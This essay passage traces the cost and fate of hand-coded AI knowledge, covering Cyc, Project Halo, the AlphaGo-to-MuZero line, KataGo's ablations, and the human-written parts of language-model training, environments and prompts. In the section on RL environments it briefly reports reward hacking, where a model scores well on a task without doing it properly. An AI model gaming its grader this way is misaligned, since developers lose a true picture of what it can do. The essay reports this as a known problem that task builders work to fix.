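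Lenat called the exact number of assertions a "red herring", because it depends heavily on how people organise what they write. His team wrote one general rule, that two occupations are usually separate, and about 1,000 assertions such as "Surgeons are doctors", instead of entering a million such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". Entering the million would have made the cost per assertion look far lower.

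The $200 million also paid for the inference engines, the editing tools and work for customers, so $6.70 is a rough average cost per fact for the whole project, not the cost of adding one more.

### What customers did with Cyc

Cyc's best-documented uses are in searching databases. Cycorp's terrorism database, which ran from 2004 to 2008, held more than 200,000 assertions about over 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. An analyst typed a question in English, Cyc suggested pieces of a formal query, and the analyst picked the ones that matched the question. Cyc then gave an answer with the reasoning behind it.

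The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, used Cyc in a similar way to find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example of a doctor searching for patients who had a bacterial infection after a particular heart operation. It also describes Lucid, a new company that was selling Cyc to banks and developing a personal assistant.

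The Cleveland project is a rare case where we can estimate the cost of moving Cyc to a new subject. Lenat said in 2019 that it required 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base. At the average rates above, that is about 8 person-years and $800,000. He also said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there. If so, the general knowledge saved people a lot of writing. But nobody outside the company has checked the 95% figure, and an assertion can appear in a chain of reasoning even if a simpler program could have reached the same answer without it.

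Some former employees had doubts about this. In anonymous online comments, they said much of what customers paid for came from algorithms that programmers had written for each project, sometimes late at night before a demonstration. One thought an ordinary database could have delivered a large part of the results. These comments cannot be verified, but they fit the company's description of itself. At a 2018 meeting of pioneers in the field, a speaker from Cycorp called it the last surviving large expert-systems company.

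An expert system applies rules from human specialists to one narrow subject. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, saved about $40 million a year with one called XCON, which checked that the parts in each customer's order would work together. XCON went into use in 1980 with fewer than 1,000 rules and had several thousand by the end of the decade. DEC needed a permanent group of specialists to maintain them, because each new product required new rules and could make old ones wrong. Lenat thought that expert systems generally began to work less well beyond about 10,000 rules. He hoped that a shared base of common sense would let them grow further and work together.

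XCON shows that hand-coded knowledge can pay for itself when the subject is small and mistakes are expensive. It also shows that maintaining the rules adds to the cost of writing them. Common-sense knowledge should need less maintenance, since facts about glass, for example, don't change with each new product, but the business rules in Cyc's commercial projects do go out of date.

### Little for outsiders to test

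Other AI researchers could not easily judge how well Cyc worked, because Cycorp never published results on a standard public test. Lenat often cited Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat thought solving these required real common sense, yet Liu found no published score for Cyc on them. Liu also found only four English sentences that Cycorp said Cyc had turned into CycL, all of them simple.

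Even researchers who shared Lenat's interest in logic and common sense were frustrated with Cyc. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus wrote in 2015 that outsiders could hardly tell what it had accomplished. A year later, Davis suggested that Cycorp pick any task and show Cyc doing it well.

In 2001, Cycorp released OpenCyc, a free version of Cyc with a small share of the knowledge base. Lenat planned to move everything into it eventually, but the last version appeared in 2012, and the company withdrew it in 2017 because it said the fragment was confusing people about what Cyc was. ResearchCyc, a larger version for academics, disappeared around 2019. Liu found no substantial applications of either. The AI projects that Hanson had expected to import Cyc's contents had over a decade to do so for free, although they never had access to the whole system.

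In 2023, the year Lenat died, he and Marcus published a defence of Cyc. They argued that a trustworthy AI must be able to reason through many steps and show how it reached its conclusions, and that language models did this unreliably. Cyc could do it because its assertions and rules were explicit. But they conceded that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding English. They proposed having a language model translate text into CycL and leaving the reasoning to Cyc.

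Cycorp still advertises its technology but shows little sign of progress towards this goal. Liu wrote to the company to ask how large Cyc now was, who was in charge, and whether anyone had tried it on the tests that developers use for language models. The company did not reply.

### Three teams take a chemistry exam

Project Halo provides much better evidence about hand-coding, because three teams encoded the same material and had their systems tested on the same exam. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan began the project in 2002. Allen wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions about most of science. As a first step, Vulcan gave each team four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook for advanced high-school students.

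Cycorp and the company Ontoprise each supplied a team, and the research institute SRI International led a third with help from Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. After the four months, Vulcan locked the systems away and gave the teams 100 new questions. The teams had two weeks to translate these into their formal languages, and a committee checked that they had not added any help in the process. Three chemistry professors then marked the answers and the explanations separately.

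Most graders gave all three systems more than 40% of the marks for correct answers, roughly equivalent to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale. The average student got 2.82. SRI scored slightly higher than Ontoprise, which scored slightly higher than Cycorp. In UT Austin's *Project Halo*, members of the SRI team concluded that people could build such systems quickly with existing technology, and that the systems could do very well on hard, unfamiliar questions.

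This is partly fair, because nobody had known whether the systems would work at all. But people had read both the textbook and the exam for them. Each team's work also cost about $10,000 per page, or $700,000 in total. At that price, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million, which Vulcan considered far too expensive for its Digital Aristotle.

Halo also informally tested whether a large stock of general knowledge helps with a new subject. Ontoprise started from nothing and wrote 345 rules to answer questions and 138 to explain the answers. SRI reused parts of a library of general concepts and added about 150 chemical laws. Cycorp started with 6,000 concepts from OpenCyc, took another 8,000 from the full system and created 1,000 new ones. Its knowledge base was about 100 times as large as either of the others, but the team could not show that the extra knowledge had helped.

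Cycorp did slightly better than the others on questions that required detailed calculations. But SRI clearly did best on the section that should have suited Cyc most, which included questions that went a little beyond the syllabus and sometimes needed common sense. Cyc was also the slowest, taking more than 12 hours on the exam, compared with 5 for SRI and 2 for Ontoprise. Some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages.

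The comparison was not perfectly fair. SRI had help from four chemists, while Cycorp relied on its own staff. Cycorp also lost marks on multiple-choice questions because its system sometimes gave more than one answer. A textbook chapter on acids may not require much common sense. Still, the broad knowledge Lenat was counting on made no visible difference here.

All three systems did very badly on some of the same questions. One basic question was how the small 3 in HNO₃ differs from a large 3 in front of it. The small 3 counts oxygen atoms in a molecule, while the large 3 counts whole molecules. The systems contained the facts needed to work this out, but had no method for comparing two things and describing how they differed. Solving this problem would have required a new method of reasoning, either written by someone or discovered by the system, rather than more facts about chemistry.

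### Why did Cyc never start to learn?

Lenat's own estimates count against the explanation that Cyc had too little knowledge, and so does Halo, where a knowledge base 100 times larger gave no clear advantage. Still, nobody can rule this explanation out without knowing how much knowledge is enough. If knowledge had been the only thing missing, we would also expect Cyc to have got noticeably better at reading as it grew, but the limited evidence on this is not encouraging. In 1994 the developers reported that Cyc could work out the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006 a Cycorp system that searched for new facts in English text produced correct sentences only about half the time.

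Perhaps the knowledge was in the wrong form. Stephen Wolfram, who created the question-answering system Wolfram Alpha, agreed with Lenat that an AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge about the world (*Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, 2023). But he thought that how to encode and use that knowledge was a separate question. Logic works well for "surgeons are doctors" but is much more awkward for irony, or for how a glass sounds just before it breaks.

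Liu suspects that much of what sentences convey cannot be translated into a language like CycL, and points to the software company ABBYY, which spent more than $80 million on a translation system that converted each sentence into a universal formal representation. By the early 2010s, ABBYY had accepted that it could not compete with Google's statistical methods. Yudkowsky gives another version of this explanation when he complains that the symbols in Cyc have no connection to real things.

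Even if Cyc's assertions were in the wrong form, they could evidently help check knowledge from other sources. Liu describes how Sarjant and colleagues used simple programs in 2009 to guess new facts from text, then had Cyc reject the ones that made no sense. This increased the common-sense knowledge in ResearchCyc by 30%. Checking facts was a much smaller role than Lenat had in mind for Cyc.

The most damaging explanation is that the whole approach was wrong, because a machine does not need hand-written common sense before it can learn from text. Lenat came close to conceding this in his last paper. He had always maintained that a program needs common sense to understand language, and that neural networks could not get it by training on text. But he and Marcus proposed using a language model to translate English into CycL. Liu points out that these positions are hard to reconcile. To translate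 the sentence about the police and the demonstrators, the model has to work out who "they" are. If it can, it has already learned from text the kind of knowledge that took 2,000 person-years to write down.

Lenat could have replied that a model might translate well and still reason badly, so Cyc would be useful for the reasoning. Someone could test this by having a language model answer a set of difficult questions alone, then with Cyc's inference engines, and then with both the engines and the full knowledge base. If the model did much better only with the knowledge base, the hand-written assertions would be adding something that it had not learned. Cycorp is in the best position to run this experiment, but it has not published results from one.

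## What happened when human knowledge was taken out of programs?

While Lenat's company kept adding knowledge to Cyc, developers of game programs were removing hand-written knowledge. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on chess knowledge from human experts. By 2019 the AI company DeepMind had built MuZero, which played chess at a superhuman level without hand-written strategy or human games, and without using the rules to look ahead.

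| Program | Strategy people wrote | Human games it learned from | Other knowledge of the game | Search method | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Features for judging positions, rules for guiding the search | Learning played little part | Rules | Alpha-beta | Beat Kasparov |
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Some features, used partly to play out games quickly | Expert games | Rules, symmetries | Monte Carlo tree search | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 and Lee Sedol 4–1 |
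| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | None | Rules, symmetries | Monte Carlo tree search | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | None | Rules | Monte Carlo tree search | Beat leading programs at chess, shogi and Go |
| MuZero (2019) | None | None | Legal moves in the current position, results of games | Monte Carlo tree search with a learned model | Matched AlphaZero, set records on Atari games |

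### From chess rules to human games

A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the parts of Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and notes that Deep Blue had most of the same parts. The score is a weighted sum of features that people chose, such as the value of the pieces, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. In an invented example, an extra pawn might add 1.0 and an exposed king subtract 0.6, for a total of 0.4.

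People also wrote rules to guide the search. Alpha-beta search skips moves that cannot change the result, which works in any game of this kind, but other shortcuts depend on knowing chess. For example, moving is usually better than passing in chess, so if a player would be winning even after a pass, the program can stop looking there. Stockfish also has a book of opening moves and tables of perfect play for endgames with few pieces.

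This approach worked much less well for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, even says that no scientist could find successful heuristics for it. Programs that combined hand-made features with tree search did reach strong amateur level, but no program beat a professional on the full board until AlphaGo did in October 2015.

To build AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through self-play. A second network learned to predict who would win from a given position. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo combined these networks with a tree search and with quick simulated games that relied on hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero used neither the human games, which were data, nor the hand-made features, which were hand-coded knowledge.

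### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero had a single network, which started with random parameters and so had no idea how to play. Given a position and the moves leading up to it, the network produced a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of who would win (v), from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeated these steps:

1. In each position, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed promising moves until it reached a new position, which the network then evaluated. The program favoured moves that had led to good positions or that the network thought likely, but gave less priority to moves it had already tried often.
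2. It counted how often the simulations had chosen each move and turned the counts into a new set of probabilities (π). Early in a game it picked its move at random according to these probabilities, so that games would differ. Later it played the most frequently chosen move.
3. At the end of the game, it used the rules to work out the winner (z).
4. The training program adjusted the network to make p closer to π and v closer to z.
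5. After every 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55%, it took over the job of generating games.

The adjustments reduced the error

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how wrong the network was about the winner, and the second measures how far its move probabilities were from the search's. The last term discourages very large parameters.

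Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but 960 of the 1,600 simulations choose it. The target for that move is then 60%. If the network estimated the player's outcome at 0.4 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, so the training program lowers the estimate for such positions. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Once the network learns to suggest those moves, the next search starts from better suggestions and can improve on them again.

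In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and at 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had itself beaten top human professionals 60–0 online.

The program rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to play some new ones more often. But it was slow to learn ladders, which human beginners learn early. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones across the board with repeated threats to capture them.

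To find out how much human games helped, DeepMind trained a network with the same design as the self-taught player to imitate human moves. This network played better at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours and went on to reach a higher level.

AlphaGo Master allows a more direct comparison, because it had the same architecture and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-made features. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, Silver and colleagues rated the version that played Lee at 3,739, Master at 4,858 and Zero at 5,185. Most of the improvement, 1,119 points, came before DeepMind removed the human knowledge. The 327 points between Master and Zero may partly reflect differences in network size or training time. In a separate test,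 a newer type of network added over 600 points, and combining the two networks into one added about another 600. Removing the human knowledge evidently did no harm, but the new architecture seems to have contributed more to the improvement.

### One program for several games

AlphaGo Zero still had some knowledge specific to Go. It treated a Go position as equivalent to its rotations and reflections, which gave it eight versions of every position to learn from. Chess lacks these symmetries, since pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero did not use them.

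DeepMind trained separate copies of AlphaZero for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, using the same network design and almost the same settings. People supplied the rules, a way to represent the board and moves, and a maximum game length. They also adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than 2, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the training games.

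AlphaZero then played 100 games against each program. It won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so what it had learned let it play well with far less search. It discovered the 12 most popular human openings for itself.

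The chess match was not entirely fair. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) reports widespread criticism that Stockfish played without its opening book and endgame tables, with little memory for its hardware and a fixed minute per move. The opening book is part of the human knowledge in a traditional program, so removing it made the comparison less informative. In 2018 DeepMind published a longer match that answered many of these complaints. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In any case, AlphaZero had reached roughly the level of the best hand-built program without any hand-written chess strategy.

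MuZero also did not use the rules during its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that AlphaZero used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero instead learned to turn a position into a list of numbers and to predict how a move would change them. The numbers only had to help predict good moves, rewards and the eventual result, so they did not have to describe the board.

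MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero while using a smaller network. The same method set a record on a collection of 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best program on 42 of them. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers.

Schrittwieser and colleagues' claim that MuZero had no knowledge of the rules is slightly too strong. Software still gave it the legal moves in the actual position and, at the end of the game, the winner. The researchers also gave it the last 100 positions in chess, instead of the 8 they used for Go, so that it could predict draws correctly. They could make this choice only because they knew the rules of chess.

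### What did the 2017 result prove?

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against more than Hanson's view of the value of human knowledge. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person. People had done this by improving and simplifying the architecture, so a sudden jump didn't even require a program to improve itself. He also thought Hanson's view implied that a single laboratory should not have been able to pull so far ahead, because adapting AI to a new subject should require parts from many companies.

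Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He thought that most real problems needed complicated combinations of such tools, and that managing the complexity was usually the hard part. When a commenter pressed him on how much AlphaGo Zero should change his mind, he answered that it was the difference between having N simple tools and N + 1.

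Another commenter objected, with good reason, that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination of tools rather than just adding to the list. AlphaGo had separate networks, human games, hand-made features and quick simulated games. AlphaGo Zero played better without most of them, so much of that detail was unnecessary, at least in Go.

Yudkowsky's argument from this to AGI works only if Go is similar to the other things an AGI must do. But the rules of Go fit into a short program, which can generate millions of games and always determine who won. Nobody can write such a program for a kitchen, let alone for running a company. MuZero makes this less of a problem, since it learned to predict the effects of its own actions. Its record on Atari still took 20 billion frames of play per game, which is more than ten years at the normal speed of 60 frames a second. That much play is practical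 for a video game because a computer can run thousands of copies at once, which it can't do for a kitchen.

Hanson's inference has a different gap, because it holds only if general tools stay narrow in practice. AlphaZero appeared less than two months later, and the same method then worked on dozens of Atari games, so counting AlphaGo Zero as one tool is a poor guide to how much work it can replace. Hanson could answer that these were still games with clear scores, and he wanted evidence from systems with much broader abilities. How general the tool is also depends on what counts as the system. A commenter pointed out that the trained network could only play Go, whereas the full system, with its search and training software, could learn other games.

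DeepMind's lead did not last long, which weakens Yudkowsky's point about a single laboratory. Facebook built a similar program, ELF OpenGo, and volunteers built another, Leela Zero. By 2019 David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, had built a stronger program than ELF OpenGo using fewer than 30 graphics processors.

### Human knowledge as a shortcut

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which also learned by playing itself from random moves, without human games. But Wu put some Go knowledge back in. This knowledge supplied half of the 18 pieces of information that KataGo received about each point on the board, including which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, a tactic AlphaGo Zero had been slow to learn, and how many empty points surrounded each group.

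He also changed what the network had to predict. AlphaGo Zero learned only who had won each game, which is one bit of information. KataGo also learned the final score and who controlled each of the 361 points. If a player lost because of one corner, training could now correct the network's judgement of that corner. Rewards and punishments had given Turing's child machine similarly little information about what it had done wrong.

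KataGo passed ELF OpenGo using about one fiftieth as much computation. To find out why, Wu ran two-day ablations, each without one of the improvements:

| What Wu removed | Elo rating after the same computation | Training needed to reach that rating with the full program = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Go-specific inputs and two small shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |
| Predictions of score and control | 1,139 | 1.65 |
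| A way for the network to combine information from the whole board | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Varying the amount of search from move to move | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Predictions of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Extra exploration of unlikely moves | 1,276 | 1.25 |

Multiplying the factors for the Go-specific changes (1.55 × 1.65) gives a speed-up of about 2.6. The other four changes, which could help in many games, give about 3.6. Human knowledge of Go therefore saved a lot of computing time, but the general improvements saved more. The runs were too short to show whether the Go knowledge would have changed KataGo's final strength.

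Hand-made inputs had helped earlier networks too. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), a network trained on human games predicted 36.8% of expert moves with the researchers' additions and 33.5% without them. Knowledge of the board's symmetry helped more than any other single addition.

Self-play can also leave gaps that training against other opponents would expose. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's changes, including the hand-made inputs, protected it from some known weaknesses of Go networks. But the researchers trained other programs against a copy of KataGo to find new weaknesses, and these programs beat it. They are a practical example of the kind of opponent in Legg's theorem.

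DeepMind relied much more on human knowledge for StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map and choose among an enormous number of actions. It first trained its program, AlphaStar, to imitate recorded human games. During later self-play, it still used human games to keep the program close to strategies people use. AlphaStar reached the highest league of human players in 2019.

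According to OpenAI's 2019 paper on OpenAI Five, its program for another complex game, Dota 2, started from random parameters and learned by playing against itself. A 2023 retrospective on the debate is therefore wrong to say that this program also needed human data, if that means recorded games. But the program's developers used their own knowledge of Dota to decide how many points it should get for intermediate achievements such as earning gold. They also wrote scripts to choose which items to buy and to control the courier that delivers them, and they limited which characters could appear. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in 2019, which shows that it didn't need human-made data to play at that level, although it did need this hand-coded knowledge.

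### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay that the economist Brad DeLong reprinted in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, argued that the history of AI showed such hand-written knowledge does not help in the long run. Researchers build in what they know because it helps within the few years of a typical project. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it eventually perform better. Sutton considered search and learning the two main methods that can do this.

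KataGo's figures show how this could happen. If the cost of computing halves every two years, waiting less than three years would give the same gain as the 2.6-fold speed-up from knowledge of Go. The knowledge would still be useful to someone who wanted a strong program now and could not afford more computers.

Sutton also gave examples from outside games. In a competition sponsored by the American defence agency DARPA in the 1970s, some speech recognition systems relied on hand-written knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical systems did better, and neural networks later improved on them with even less built-in knowledge. Machine translation also moved from hand-written grammar and dictionaries to statistical systems and then neural networks. ABBYY spent heavily on a hand-written approach that these later methods overtook.

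The new speech and translation systems still depended on people, however, because they learned from recordings that people had transcribed and documents that people had translated. This human-made data replaced hand-coded knowledge, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed neither. It learned from games it played against itself, but a company without a large collection of translations could not produce one that way.

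Deep Blue is also a weaker example than Sutton suggests. He attributes its victory to massive search, but that search used features and shortcuts that chess experts had refined. DeLong asks how many problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply. Sutton's examples come from areas where people could easily generate or collect a lot of data.

Sutton's conclusion partly supports both sides of the debate over AGI. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which resembles Hanson's view. But he concluded that people should therefore not write those contents, and should build only methods that can find the complexity themselves. This is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion that one master trick could produce all the content.

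The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that these programs still depend on human ingenuity. People no longer write rules for recognising a cat, but they designed networks that can recognise one anywhere in a picture, and they choose and label the training pictures. Gary Marcus, who later defended Cyc with Lenat, had similarly argued in 2018 that AlphaGo Zero's tree search was a sophisticated piece of human design that the program did not have to learn.

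DeepMind's own figures support Marcus. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's final network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the first version of AlphaGo. Search added 2,130 points. Comparison with older designs showed that the network's general design also mattered a lot. So AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it a search method and a network design as well as the rules.

But Brooks and Marcus mostly describe architecture, which programmers don't have to rewrite for each subject. DeepMind used the same search for Go, chess and shogi, and, with small changes, for Atari. To move AlphaZero from chess to shogi, people had to write the new rules and a way to represent captured pieces that return to the board, but they didn't have to work out what a good shogi position looks like.

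## How much of a language-model system is written by hand?

AlphaZero needed little hand-written knowledge of each game, but a language-model product has many more parts. Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, has about half a million lines of ordinary software around its model. People also wrote the code that trained the model, chose the text and exercises it was trained on, and gave it instructions. Comparing all this with Cyc requires separating the general machinery, which works for any subject, from the knowledge of particular subjects.

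### The code that learns

In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published *microgpt.py*, a 200-line Python program that contains everything needed to train a small transformer and generate text with it (Karpathy, 2026). The program splits text into symbols, predicts each symbol from the ones before it, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters.

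Karpathy's example learns from a list of 32,000 names. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), it has 4,192 parameters and 27 possible symbols (the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name). Before training, the program guesses, giving the correct symbol a probability of about 1 in 27, or 3.7%. After 1,000 training steps of one name each, the typical probability is about 9%, which is enough to produce plausible new names. The code contains no rules about names, and it would learn just as well from a list of villages.

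Without the code beyond these 200 lines, which Karpathy calls "just efficiency", a useful model would never finish training. Legg's short predictor likewise needed an impossible amount of computation. Karpathy's nanochat, from October 2025, trains a small chatbot with about $100 of rented computing time. It has around 8,000 lines and relies on PyTorch, which is far larger. Companies that train the biggest models also need software to divide the work among thousands of chips and recover when some of them fail. This software can take skilled engineers years to write, but it contains no knowledge of subjects such as glass or employment law.

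### Choosing the text

People also write rules for choosing the training text. Meta's 2024 technical report on Llama 3, a model anyone can download, describes how its developers prepared about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. They deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents, which removed text such as website menus. To find good pages, they trained small programs on the judgements of an earlier model, Llama 2. About half of the final text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was code and 8% was multilingual.

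Deleting repeated lines is useful for every subject. Making a quarter of the text mathematical is a decision about one subject, but a single number specifies it. The developers also tested different mixtures on small models first, so they didn't have to rely on their own knowledge to get the numbers right. Hardly any of this is hand-coded knowledge, although whether the text itself counts as knowledge that people built is a separate question.

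### Paying experts again

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so developers train it further to answer questions well. They train it on example answers written by people. They also have it attempt tasks many times and reinforce the attempts that score well. For a legal question about a customer who cut her hand on a broken glass, a lawyer might write a complete answer, or a grading guide that gives points for identifying who was responsible and citing the right law.

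An environment is a practice task that the model can act in, with software that checks the result. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes one for legal work. Its builders made copies of Google's office programs and filled them with documents from an invented case, partly with the help of AI. The model has to work out an oil tanker company's maximum liability from these documents, and a grading guide lists what a correct answer must contain.

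The example answers are human-made data, but the grading guide is closer to hand-coded knowledge, because the grader uses it as written. It has the same role as the rules of Go in AlphaGo Zero's training. However, one set of rules was enough for millions of games, while the guide for the tanker case can't be used for a different case. The office programs are more reusable, since an accountant's exercises could run in the same copies.

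Writing good tasks is also harder than writing rules for a board game. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, draws on interviews with 18 people from AI companies and their suppliers. One of their main concerns was reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Builders then have to revise the task until the trick no longer works. The interviewees also reported rapid growth in tasks based on office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, after an earlier focus on mathematics and code.

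The cost of the training that follows pretraining has risen quickly. *RL Environments* gives estimates by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who put it at under $1 million for Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and over $50 million for Llama 3.1 a year later, when about 200 people worked on the training. These totals include computing and engineers' time. Lambert estimated that Tulu 3, an academic project that bought no human data, still cost more than $1 million.

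According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That would be five times what Cyc cost in four decades. The discussion may not have led to that spending, and much of the money would pay for software rather than experts' knowledge. Still, companies that rely on learning are evidently willing to pay people for a lot of subject-specific work.

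Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* explains why a single task can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task, uses 500,000 tokens in each, and costs $15 per million tokens to run:

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

If developers use a task in five training runs, the computing costs $2,400, so it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars by accepting a badly written task. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in this conclusion. If a company spent $2,400 on writing each task, $1 billion would buy about 400,000 tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports that tests of AI systems usually have only a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, far too few to train a model. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to generate the rest with software.

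### Are these expert systems in a new form?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, took all this preparation as a sign that AGI was not close. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that teaching models to use Excel and web browsers beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. People don't need special training in every program they might one day use.

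He quoted Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who compared the work to the era of expert systems. Experts used to write down rules, and now they supply many examples of their reasoning for models to imitate. Millidge concluded that models still lack the "critical core of learning" that an AGI must have. The comparison holds for the effort required of experts, but the resulting systems differ. XCON could only apply the rules that DEC's specialists had given it, while a model trained on a thousand spreadsheets can often handle one it has never seen. Patel's argument depends on how far this ability extends.

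Patel illustrated the point with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replied that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that her next task would need another set of training examples. He thinks people are valuable because nobody has to prepare training examples for every small part of their jobs. This is in effect the porting test from the draughts program, applied to hundreds of small tasks a day.

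Patel considered the objection that it is cheaper to teach a skill once, in training, than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought most jobs depend heavily on what people learn at a particular company. His concession weakens his argument more than he allows, because even a model that learned as well as a person might be worth training in Excel before millions of customers used it. Spending on such training therefore doesn't by itself show how well models learn.

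Another objection is that companies only need to build an AI good enough at AI research, which could then find a better way to learn. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. He added that an AI researcher doesn't need to know PowerPoint, but a company may teach it because customers will pay for it. A reader of the essay replied that models don't have to make the discovery alone. Suppose better learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace. A few years from now, 5 to 15 years of work would remain, and models that did nearly all the programming might shorten that to one to three years.

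The same reader suggested that enough varied environments could produce a general ability to handle new situations, much as pretraining on varied text produced common sense. Even if models need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies can collect it at the same time. The reader admitted that this would not work for skills that nobody can practice a thousand times, such as fighting a war.

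A developer could test Patel's argument by measuring how much training each new subject needs. If the hundredth kind of office work takes as many expert-written tasks as the tenth, he is right that the companies are adding skills one by one. If it takes far fewer, the model is learning something more general, and the hand-written part may stop growing. Lenat similarly predicted that each assertion added to Cyc would make the next one easier to learn. Patel expected models to get better at learning from experience, but thought they would take another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level.

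### Instructions in plain English

Developers write principles for how a model should behave and use them in training. In a 2022 experiment, Anthropic's researchers wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm, had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers in light of them, and trained it on the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much longer documents. These mainly cover general values and priorities, with some guidance on particular subjects such as medicine.

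A system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's request. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counted 169 lines in Claude Code's prompt, plus 851 lines describing its tools. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported that the company had removed over 80% of the prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its own coding tests. For example, the old prompt discouraged comments in code and limited them to one short line, while the new one has an instruction to write code that resembles the code around it.

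Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* that much of the old prompt corrected things the model should already have known. Later models behaved correctly without the reminders. This suggests that hand-written instructions can be temporary, but people may now be doing that work elsewhere. If the newer models learned when to write comments from tasks that programmers had prepared, the prompt became shorter because programmers had prepared more tasks.

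Skill files are more likely to last. They contain instructions that a model opens only when a task requires them, and Anthropic recommends using them for knowledge particular to a person, team or product. A restaurant might write that staff record each broken glass in a certain spreadsheet and tell the manager after the fifth in one evening. A model could not learn this rule from public text. The rule is fully hand-coded, but unlike with an assertion in Cyc, nobody has to write down what a glass is, because the model has already learned that. Claude Code now also saves its own notes between sessions, so the model can write some of this knowledge itself.

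### Half a million lines around the model

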